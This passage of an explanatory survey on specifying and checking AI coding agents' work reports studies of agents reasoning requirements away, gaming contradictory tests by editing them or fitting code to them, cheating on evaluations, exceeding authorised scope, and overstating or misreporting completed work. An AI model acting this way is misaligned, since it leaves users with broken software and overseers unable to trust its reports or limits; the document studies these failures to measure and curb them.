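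CodeSpecBench suggests that models make different errors on small and large tasks. On single functions, 82.0% of GPT-5-mini's specifications accepted all the correct cases, but only 59.7% rejected all the incorrect ones, so they tended to be too loose. On repository issues, 57.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's specifications rejected the faulty behaviour, but only 37.4% accepted all the correct behaviour, so they tended to be too strict. The scoring is harsh, since one wrong verdict in over a hundred tests fails a specification. These models also date from 2025. Even imperfect specifications helped somewhat when Qwen3-32B used its own to choose among ten of its programs, raising the share of correct first choices from 71.2% to 73.9%.

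The newer model in SWE-Proof usually described each function correctly but covered too few functions. Its specifications left out part of the required behaviour in 42.5% of cases, while the next most common fault, rejecting correct code, occurred in 13.1%. A specification of the export with the same omission fault might describe `select_rows` correctly but leave out the code that writes the tax rate into each row. Language models audited the specifications, so these rates are estimates.

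### What a correct specification is worth

Without help, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues in SWE-Proof, measured by the benchmark's hidden tests. When it wrote its own specification and verified its code against that specification, the rate barely changed (83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the verification tool). With a correct formal specification, it resolved 94.0% to 96.2%. Part of this gain came from the specification identifying which functions to change. That information alone raised the rate to 88.2%.

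Ma and colleagues conclude that writing the specification is the bottleneck. But the supplied specifications may make the approach look more effective than it is, because the agents that wrote them had seen the correct patch and the hidden tests. The agents adjusted each specification until code that satisfied it should pass those tests. OpenAI's audit found that some of these tests require things the issue never mentions. A specification that includes those requirements fills gaps in the task description as well as formalizing it.

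An English specification in EARS form helped just as much, raising the score to 97.8%. The formal version had an advantage only under stricter checks, which differed between the two groups. When auditors searched for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the reference patch, the score with EARS fell to 80.0%. With formal specifications, 94% of the issues still passed when the agent also had to supply a proof. A proof rules out every violation of the specification, while the audit can penalise a patch for differing from the reference patch in ways the specification permits.

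This may also explain why the audit rejected nearly a third of the unaided agent's passing patches. On the same benchmark, TestJack, which discarded tests that required more than the description did, found violations in only 7.6%.

### Will cheap proofs make formal methods ordinary?

Formal verification has mostly been limited to safety-critical software because it is so expensive. Thakur and colleagues cite seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that took more than 20 person-years. Agents could do much of that work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, 2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 318 statements in one project without an expert's help. Earlier model-based provers had proved barely one in eight. If proofs come to require this little expert labor, a small company could afford them for its payment or tax code.

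Someone still has to specify what to prove. CLEVER's annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification for a single small function and another 15 reviewing it, and half of the specifications were arguably wrong. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce this work, and it makes a faulty specification more dangerous if people trust a verified program without reading what was proved about it.

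Some requirements also don't fit a contract well. A proof can establish that clicking the download button calls `select_rows`, but not that customers will find the button. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events at unpredictable times. In an extension of SWE-Proof to SWE-Bench Pro, 22 of 266 tasks failed with every verification tool because the change had no effect that preconditions and postconditions could express. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code. The share of such failures would probably be larger for tasks about web pages.

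When code relies on an outside service such as a database, a proof about the code has to assume how the service behaves, because nobody can verify the whole database system. For example, the proof might assume that a query returns all of a customer's items. If the database returns at most 1,000 rows, the proof remains valid, but a file built from the results will be incomplete for any customer with more items than that. Ma and colleagues test such assumptions by running the real functions on many inputs, which can refute an assumption but not prove it.

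When a requirement changes, the proof has to change too. If the owner decides to include cancelled orders and mark them, the postcondition for `select_rows` needs rewriting and the old proof no longer applies. In Vero, agents that rewrote code sometimes broke proofs elsewhere in the project. Formal methods also have an advantage when requirements change, because an agent may be able to prove that a new rule contradicts an old one. Vero accepts such proofs as reports of a faulty specification, and they exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

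### Specifications for people who can't read them

The shop owner can't check a formula with $\forall$ in it, so one proposed remedy is to translate the formula back into English. In claimcheck, one model describes the formal specification without access to the original request, so it can't just repeat it. A second model compares the description with the request. For the first postcondition, the description might be "every row is an item this customer ordered", and the second model should flag that nothing requires the ordered items to appear.

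Claimcheck caught 94.5% of the mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the faithful contracts on the Dafny examples. On the Lean examples, it caught 88.4% of the mismatches. The examples are short textbook programs and competition problems. The tool's advantage over a single well-informed prompt nearly disappeared with the strongest judge tested in one version. Because claimcheck compares the specification with the request, any gap in the request remains, such as whether to produce one row per order or one per item.

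Councilman and colleagues make the formal language resemble English so that the user can read and confirm it. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs written in Ansible, a language for setting up computers. On 21 tasks, it verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. These figures measure the verifier, not how reliably users spot a wrong specification. The approach also relies on a narrow subject with a limited vocabulary, which an online shop doesn't have.

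Concrete examples are probably the best option for the export. A tool could show the owner altered versions of Ana's correct six-row file that the specification still allows. With the first postcondition, one would be an empty file, which the owner would reject immediately. With the repaired one, it might be a file with the rows in random order, and the owner would have to decide whether that matters. Showing a file that the specification forbids can reveal the opposite fault, that it excludes something the owner would accept. But the examples have to expose the right differences, and a handful can't cover everything a formula permits.

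The first postcondition may still be worth proving. It is useless as a full specification, but it guarantees that no customer's file contains another customer's items. The owner can understand that rule in plain English, it is unlikely to change, and a violation would be serious. The shop could prove this one property and rely on the scenarios for the rest.

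## Clear requirements that agents still do not meet

The fifth line of the export's specification requires the file to leave out cancelled orders. It is short, the owner has confirmed it, and it has its own scenario. An agent can still deliver an export that includes cancelled orders, in at least three ways:

- *Overlooking the requirement.* The agent reads line 5, spends most of its effort on time zones and never writes the filter.
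- *Reasoning the requirement away.* The agent plans to filter out cancelled orders, then notices that the orders page shows them and decides that the file should match the page.
- *Satisfying the test instead of the requirement.* The agent makes Ana's scenario pass with code that works only for her data, so other customers still get their cancelled orders.

Customers end up with a wrong tax return in each case, but the remedies differ. A checklist should help an agent that forgot line 5, but it may do nothing for one that remembers the line and has decided it doesn't apply.

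### Specification satisficing

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, study how agents reason requirements away. They take the word "satisficing" from Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough. By their definition, an agent exhibits specification satisficing on a requirement $r$ when three conditions hold:

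1. The agent considers an implementation choice that meets $r$.
2. It commits to another choice it has considered, which doesn't meet $r$.
3. It accepts this other choice.

The agent can accept a choice that breaks the requirement $r$ because it judges the choice by its own premises. Let $D$ be the task description and $B_t$ the agent's premises when it commits to the choice, including conclusions it has drawn while working. The accepted choice meets $r$ under $B_t$ but not under $D$. The agent's reason for accepting it is whatever in $B_t$ made the difference and doesn't follow from $D$. In the export example, the reason is the agent's belief that the file should match the orders page, though the owner never wrote that.

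Wang and Zhang distinguish four kinds of reason. The examples in the last column are for the shop.

| Kind of reason | What the agent concludes | Example from the export |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else, which the code does meet | "Leave out cancelled orders" is about the money, so their rows can stay with a price of zero |
| Narrowed scope | Some of the cases it covers won't arise | Hardly anyone orders late on New Year's Eve, so UTC will do |
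| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | If the database fails halfway, a partial file with a warning is acceptable |
| Perceived conflict | It clashes with another requirement and can give way | Line 1 asks for a row for each item, so cancelled items get one too |

### Two failed tests out of 69

One of their cases comes from DeepSWE, the benchmark of 113 long tasks. The agent, running on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into objects with typed fields. When some fields of the input can't be converted, the new feature should still convert the others and return a `PartialResult` that records which fields succeeded and which failed. A `refine` method then accepts new data. The description requires `refine` to return a new result, "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields", where "structured"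 means successfully converted.

Suppose field `a` was converted to 1, while `b` and `c` failed. Someone then calls `refine` with `a = 5` and `b = 2`. The new result should have `a = 1` and `b = 2`, and `c` should still count as failed.

The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which is correct. But `c` would then lose its original error message. To keep the message, which the task doesn't require, the agent merged the new data into the whole original input and converted everything again, which changes `a` to 5. In its reasoning it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and took "preserving" to mean that the fields would still be present in the result. The code failed two of the 69 tests, so the task counted as failed.

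The agent could meet the requirement without losing the error message. In a later run, it did so by keeping the original input and applying the new data only to the failed fields, and all 69 tests passed.

### Asking the agent for advice on the task

The later run used SATISFIX, the remedy that Wang and Zhang propose. An agent that has accepted a choice doesn't regard it as a mistake, so asking it to look for mistakes may not bring the choice up. SATISFIX instead asks about the task description, just before the agent starts to write code:

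1. The agent receives a message that claims to come from the people who maintain the task and may revise its text. As their adviser, it reports each place where it concluded that a requirement could be handled differently from what the text states, with its choice and its reason.
2. A further message withdraws the pretence, apologises for it and confirms that the task hasn't changed. The agent lists alternatives to each reported choice and plans how to check the choice against the description and the project, without settling anything yet.
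3. The agent carries out the checks, decides whether to keep or change each choice, and completes the task.

In the first step of the cattrs run, the agent reported that its choice violated a strict reading of the requirement. It then reread the sentence and changed its plan.

Wang and Zhang compared SATISFIX with three existing methods in which a model corrects its own work. The table shows averages over four runs on DeepSWE with GPT-5.6 Luna.

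| Method | What the model does | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works as usual | 44.25% | $0.64 |
| DeCRIM | Checks its work against a list of the requirements | 44.25% | $0.65 |
| ProgCo | Writes and runs a program to verify its work | 46.24% | $0.81 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its work over several rounds | 46.24% | $2.02 |
| SATISFIX | Reports its departures as an adviser, then rechecks them | 50.22% | $0.90 |

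The gain of six percentage points is about seven more tasks out of 113. The variation between runs suggests that this gain is unlikely to be due to chance, though the lead over Self-Refine is less certain. Two other models gained four and six points on the same benchmark.

The checklist in DeCRIM didn't help at all, which suggests that the agent's failures were not mainly due to forgotten requirements. This isn't conclusive, because the same model did the checking and may have approved its own omissions.

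To find out which part of SATISFIX mattered, Wang and Zhang removed one part at a time. The complete method solved 49.6% of tasks in its first run. When they asked the same question directly, without the adviser role, the rate fell to 43.4%, the same as the unaided agent's. When they kept the role but left out the recheck, it fell only to 47.8%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from getting the agent to mention the choice. Each figure comes from a single run, and runs of the same method can easily differ by several points, so this evidence is weaker than the four-run comparison.

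### How much of this is real ambiguity?

GPT-5.6 Luna reported 90 choices of the four kinds, in 61 of the 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 227, in 105 tasks. Some of these choices may be sensible readings of vague sentences rather than excuses, since Yao and colleagues found that DeepSWE contains under-specified descriptions. Wang and Zhang don't measure how many of the choices broke a clear requirement. Their annotators classified what the agents reported, not what the final code did, and included reports in which the agent was still undecided. The question also encourages such reports, because an agent advising on a text will look for vague passages.

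The success rates offer some evidence, because rereading a requirement should help an agent correct a bad choice if the requirement is clear but not if it is ambiguous. The table covers the tasks in which Luna reconsidered a choice of each kind.

| Kind of reason | Tasks | Solved without SATISFIX | Solved with SATISFIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | 32 | 49.2% | 53.1% |
| Narrowed scope | 19 | 40.8% | 42.1% |
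| Lowered standard | 19 | 48.7% | 73.7% |
| Perceived conflict | 12 | 39.6% | 50.0% |

The gain is largest for lowered standards, which are the hardest to blame on the wording, and small for reinterpretations. This would make sense if many of the reinterpreted sentences really were ambiguous. But the groups are small, and DeepSeek V4 Flash does not show this pattern. Its gains were at most 2.5 points for every kind. When DeepSeek reported three or more choices in a task, it did worse with SATISFIX (44.4%) than without it (54.2%).

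The cattrs requirement doesn't look very ambiguous. The sentence limits the new data to failed fields and separately requires the other fields to be preserved. The agent reported that the text was unclear about whether new data may overwrite a converted field, but its reading contradicts both parts of the sentence.

SATISFIX leaves the agent to settle every case alone, even those that only the requirement's owner can settle. An agent working with a real owner would not have to do this. It could send its list before writing any code, and the owner could reject the zero-price rows in a few seconds. If the list also raises a fair question about line 1, the owner can reword that line.

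### When the tests contradict the specification

The agents on DeepSWE couldn't see the tests that graded them. In ordinary development an agent usually can see the tests, and it may then try to pass them at the expense of the requirement. This is hard to measure because a patch that passes may also be correct. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks whose tests no correct patch can pass.

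They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and had a language model alter the tests. In the *one-off* version, one test expects a wrong result. In the *conflicting* version, the original test is kept alongside a copy that expects a different result. For the export, the scenario for line 5 might require four rows where the specification gives three. Any patch that passes the altered tests therefore violates the specification. The instructions told agents to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to change the tests.

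GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that passed the tests but didn't do what the description required. Difficulty doesn't seem to be the cause, since agents broke the specification more often on tasks that had been easy before the change.

The conditions of the work made a large difference:

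- *Wording.* On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5's rate was 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. On SWE-bench tasks the wording mattered less, with 66% under looser instructions against 54%.
- *Access to the tests.* Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but agents then also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevents edits and does not stop an agent from fitting its code to them.
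- *Repeated attempts.* Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised honest success from 80% to 83% on average, and violations from 33% to 38%.
- *A way out.* When GPT-5 could end the run by flagging the task for a person, its rate fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less to this option.

These models date from 2025. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested newer ones on 20 small Python tasks of the same design, with one contradictory test out of five. Each model made 120 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never broke the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol broke it in 86% of attempts, Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them, and three other models in 65% to 69%. Telling the agent that a human auditor would review every change had no reliable effect.

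Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an inconsistent test can lead an agent to make an honest repair and report it, and that an obviously impossible task leaves the agent unsure what its user expects. This objection applies well to the main experiment by Ozer and Nti, who told agents to follow the specification but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. These two instructions can't both be met. When they added one sentence giving the specification priority over a contradictory test, there were no violations in 280 attempts across all seven models. The agents had evidently been able to follow the specification before, but put the tests first when nothing told them otherwise. The added sentence also alerted agents to a possible contradiction, which could account for some of the effect.

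The objection is weaker against Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, whose instructions covered the conflict. GPT-5 still passed more than half of their SWE-bench tasks. One sentence about conflicts may be enough for a small function but not for a large repository, or newer models may follow such a sentence better. The two experiments don't show which explanation is right. For the owner, the sentence takes little effort to add: "If a scenario contradicts one of the five lines, follow the line and tell me."

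Phan and colleagues built tasks that look solvable but leave a forbidden shortcut available. In their software tasks, an agent must fix an issue from its description without searching the project's history for the existing fix. Across nine current agents, the share of tasks with at least one attempt at such a search ranged from 0% to 68%. GPT-6 Sol's rate was 0% on these tasks but averaged 72% over all ten kinds of task, so good behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another. Searching the history for an existing fix is normal practice for programmers, and it is a violation only when the aim is to test what the agent can do unaided.

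### A capability figure that depends on the rules

When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon* in June 2026, the result depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

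| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though both are based on the same attempts by the same model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

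Scoring the rule-breaking attempts as failures assumes that the model would have failed every one of those tasks if it had followed the rules, which is probably too pessimistic. Discarding them assumes that those tasks resemble the remaining ones, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Scoring them as successes assumes that passing the tests is all the task requires. The lowest figure is the most relevant to somebody who wants to hand work over, because an export that passes by breaking the rules is no use to the shop. That figure could still change with the wording of the tasks and prompts, which METR thinks also affects how often a model cheats.

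### Limits on scope

In many of these violations, the agent broke a limit on how it may work rather than a rule about the finished program. Such limits are requirements too. For example, the owner might want the agent to leave the checkout alone and stay out of the live customer database. Neither limit appears in the export's five lines, and no scenario about Ana's file would show that the agent had broken one.

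Agents can also find reasons to ignore these limits. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute without OpenAI's usual safeguards, GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had expressly forbidden it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from the company's own test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none. Since GPT-6 Astra still exceeded its scope in the institute's tests, a perfect score on one test of scope doesn't establish that a model respects limits in general.

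Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because in internal tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported its actions. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems finds it difficult to balance persistence against staying in scope. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and claims that its documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). That claim concerns the finished work, and an agent can produce a well-made spreadsheet after reading a database it had no permission to open.

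The shop can enforce some limits without relying on the agent's judgment. It can give the agent an account with no access to the live database, and it can run a command that lists every changed file outside the export. Other limits, such as not contacting customers for test data, may have to remain written instructions in the specification.

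## How far an agent's report of its own work can be relied on

When the export is ready, the agent gives the owner a work report, perhaps after running several hundred commands that nobody watched. The owner may read nothing else before accepting the feature. The agent that later builds the monthly e-mail may start in a fresh session with only the code and this report. If the first agent wrote that cancelled orders are left out, neither the owner nor the second agent has an obvious reason to check that claim.

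*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. The episodes became less common, but the share that involved misreporting grew. These figures include only the misreports that a developer noticed and objected to.

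### Comparing claims with the records

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked reports whether or not anyone had objected to them. They drew 500 sessions at random from *SWE-chat* (2026), the collection of real sessions that Liu and colleagues also used. They took one report from each session that had one and kept the 435 that described work on a task. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the agent's *trajectory*, the record of its messages, commands and their outputs up to that point, and a second verified the result.

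The researchers counted a claim as faithful if the records supported all of it, including its conditions and the version of the code it referred to. They counted it as unfaithful if the records contradicted it, or if the agent asserted something specific that the records didn't establish. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful, and the researchers left a claim unresolved if the records couldn't settle it.

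Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim: 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The sampling error is about 4.5 percentage points either way, and the true share could be higher because unresolved claims were not counted as unfaithful. The sessions come from developers who agreed to log their work on public projects, so the results may differ for company code.

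A claim can be unfaithful without being a lie, or even false. For example, an agent that says its fix works without having checked may be right.

Unfaithful claims also tend to occur together in the same reports. The researchers later used 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports to test a detector, and their published rates imply that about 484 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. With nearly six claims per report, about 73% of reports would contain at least one unfaithful claim if errors were independent, roughly twice the observed share. An owner who finds one unfaithful claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the others.

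Studies of pull requests are much more reassuring. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests by agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports that agents' descriptions are consistently close in meaning to the changes they describe.

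These tests are coarser. Gong and colleagues' score compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code, and checks whether the description and the code match in file types and kind of task. The description "Leaves out cancelled orders" would fit a change that adds a filter, whether or not the filter works. The score detected only 55% of the descriptions that human annotators had judged misaligned. The results are compatible if agents usually describe the right change but often overstate what it achieves.

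### Claims that agents took back

Yang and colleagues used a separate sample to learn what kinds of mistakes agents make. They started from the misreports that Tang and colleagues had identified and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims. The examples in the last column are for the shop.

| Kind of mistake | Share of the 339 claims | Example from the export |
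|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "The export is finished", when line 4 has no code |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "The file has six rows", when it has five |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | "Excel can't open files with semicolons" |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Test results from before the last edit, reported as results for the final code |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two kinds. Overstated success takes three forms:

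- *Overstated completeness* (110 claims). The agent reports the whole job as done, but a required part is missing. In one session, the task was to offer domains in a dropdown list. The agent changed one form, saw the project build without errors and reported "All changes are in place". The page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still had plain text boxes.
- *Overstated condition handling* (71 claims). The agent promises behaviour that fails under a condition the promise covers. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user that a new search would show all serious findings. The page's own searches always requested 100 results, so the new default never applied.
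- *Intermediate results as functional proof* (56 claims). The agent treats a real but partial check as proof of the final result. One agent tested a plugin by itself, with a stand-in for the program it belonged to, and it started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

The agents in these cases did real work, and some ran real checks, so a passing build or test is poor evidence for a broader claim in the same report.

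The 69.3% is a share of claims that a user noticed and an agent then withdrew, not of the 435 randomly chosen reports. Users probably notice a missing dropdown more easily than a wrong row count, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the misreports that nobody challenges.

Dealing with a misreport took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes.

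### Claiming to have read everything

In a controlled test for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing the 100 files of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to that file had reached the agent.

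Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs they falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full after opening only one.

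Omissions are less clear-cut. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had read only 136 of them. Most readers would probably take this to mean that it had reviewed all 221.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but readers could tell from the admission that more checking was needed.

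In another experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents, which are additional agents that do part of the work. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of these with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Overall, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to allow subagents.

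These rates don't carry over to feature work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent that adds an export has no reason to open every file. The closest case in the shop would be a request to check every page that shows orders. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of a finished task, but didn't test this.

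### Claims about code that never ran

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied work closer to feature development. In this benchmark, coding agents build, extend or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The researchers compared each coding agent's final report with what the agent had run and delivered and the feedback it had received.

The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on agents that the coding agent had tried to improve. In all nine, the coding agent claimed to have completed the work, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. GPT-5.5 described improvements that were in a later revision,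 not in the one it delivered.

Nine of 61 reports is about 15%, well below the 37% that Yang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues counted only completion claims that were contradicted, while Yang and colleagues looked at all kinds of claims and also counted those that went beyond the evidence.

A completion report can match the records even when the work is poor. Coding agents built 50 new agents, and the records did not contradict 17 of the completion reports. Only three of the 50 agents scored above 50 out of 100 on hidden cases, so at least 14 of those 17 reports described an agent that scored 50 or less. The coding agents had seen only two practice cases for each task, and a report could be accurate about those cases even if the agent it described failed on others.

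### A report that someone can check

The owner's specification affects how far anyone can check the report. Suppose the agent hands over the export with this:

> The CSV export is complete and works correctly. All tests pass, and it is ready for customers.

No record can show whether the export "works correctly", because the agent doesn't define the phrase. "All tests pass" doesn't specify which tests ran or on which version of the code. "Complete" is a claim about all five lines of the specification, so somebody has to check each one.

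Yang and colleagues recommend that a completion claim state which version it covers, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains unverified. For a specification with five numbered requirements and a scenario for each, the agent could do this in a short table. The results below are for one saved version of the code, commit `7c1e04a`.

| Requirement | Evidence | Still open |
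|---|---|---|
| 1. One row per item, own orders only | Scenario 1 passed | Tried with two customers |
| 2. Tax rate in each row | Scenario 2 passed | Refunded items |
| 3. Year by New York time | Scenario 3 passed | Tried only at the end of 2025 |
| 4. Error message instead of a partial file | None: the test database can't fail halfway | The whole requirement |
| 5. Cancelled orders left out | Scenario 5 passed | Orders with only some items cancelled |

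> All 212 earlier tests passed on the same commit. I have not opened the file in a spreadsheet. You did not specify a file name, so I chose `orders-2025.csv`.

A programmer can check the claim "cancelled orders are left out, scenario 5, commit `7c1e04a`" by finding the test result for that commit or running the scenario again. The agent could not have reported this as a met requirement if it had only the original one-sentence request, because that request didn't mention cancelled orders.

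An agent's report can also be too cautious. "I made some changes to the orders page, please test everything" contains no false claim, but it leaves out the four scenarios that passed. Yang and colleagues therefore propose scoring such a report below one that states what the agent established. They haven't tested whether better reports lead developers to better decisions.

### Checking reports automatically

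If a claim names its evidence, software can check it with little interpretation. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that mechanically compares exact claims with the source they cite. The system sends claims that need interpretation to a model that is given only the claim and the cited passage. For the export, a short program could confirm that scenario 5 passed on the named commit.

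*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) uses a similar check to decide whether a run may end as complete. Each required claim must cite a record from the same task that shows a successful action and matches the claim's details. The guarantee holds only if the list of requirements states what the user intended. If line 5 were missing from the list, the run could pass the check even with cancelled orders in the file.

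Most reports don't cite evidence this neatly, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the trajectory before it, picks out the checkable claims and looks in the trajectory for evidence on each. Its instructions draw on the kinds of mistakes found in the 339 withdrawn claims. The researchers compared it with the same model given the same material and a single question, whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report. The published rates imply these counts for the 2,356 claims:

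| | FaithDetector | Single question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 | 78 |

FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the single question. Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as Ask-F1 does. FaithDetector's F1 was 97.21% on faithful claims and 88.91% on unfaithful ones. The second score is more useful here because most claims are faithful and therefore easier to get right.

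In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, and the single question did not. One false alarm concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The annotators accepted that the command had created the file, but FaithDetector required separate confirmation.

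About 3.3% of the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag were unfaithful. If errors were independent, a report with five unflagged claims would have about a 16% chance of including an unfaithful one. The real chance is probably lower because unfaithful claims cluster. But the 3.3% figure may be too low, because the researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, and the figure leaves out claims that nobody extracted from a report.

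FaithDetector needs the agent's trajectory, so an owner who receives only a report and the changed files can't use it. A model that judges the closing message alone is a poor substitute, because model judges treat confident closing language as evidence of success, as Advani found in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). In one suite of tasks with personal apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of the failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion.

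Even a complete trajectory can't show what happened on the live server after the run ended. FaithDetector checks only the claims in a report, so it would probably flag nothing when an agent doesn't mention a gap, as many did in the file reviews. Yang and colleagues add that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it.

A faithful report can also describe unfinished work. If the table for the export is accurate, FaithDetector should flag nothing in it, even though nobody has checked line 4 and the export doesn't yet meet the shop's definition of done. Before customers use the file for their taxes, the owner still has to read the last column and have someone test what happens when the database fails.

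## How much trust a passed check justifies

Suppose a programmer makes the test database fail halfway through an export, and the export shows an error message, as line 4 requires. All five scenarios now pass, and so do the 212 earlier tests. The owner still has to decide whether customers should use the file for their taxes, which depends on how likely a feature is to be right once it has passed checks like these.

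### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trust* is a developer's willingness to rely on something, and *trustworthiness* is whether that reliance is warranted. An owner who releases the export without looking at it trusts it, whether or not it is trustworthy. Baltes and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, draw this distinction and warn against treating acceptance of code as a sufficient measure of trust.

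Acceptance doesn't reliably measure how much a developer trusts a change, although it is easy to count. Developers may accept a change they doubt because a deadline is close or the change is easy to undo, and they may reject one they believe is correct because the code is ugly. Acceptance also doesn't show whether the change deserves trust, because an export that wrongly dates orders by UTC is still wrong after someone approves it.

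Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its 2026 survey. According to Libnanews' *Developers*, almost half of the respondents trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it for important decisions. The respondents may not be typical, because they were volunteers recruited partly through Stack Overflow's own site and mailing list.

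In the previous year's survey, trust in AI's accuracy fell by about ten points. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports a fall from 40% to 29%, while The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports a fall from 43% to 33%, apparently because the two count the answers differently. The 2026 figure doesn't show that trust has recovered, because it covers only work that developers can easily verify.

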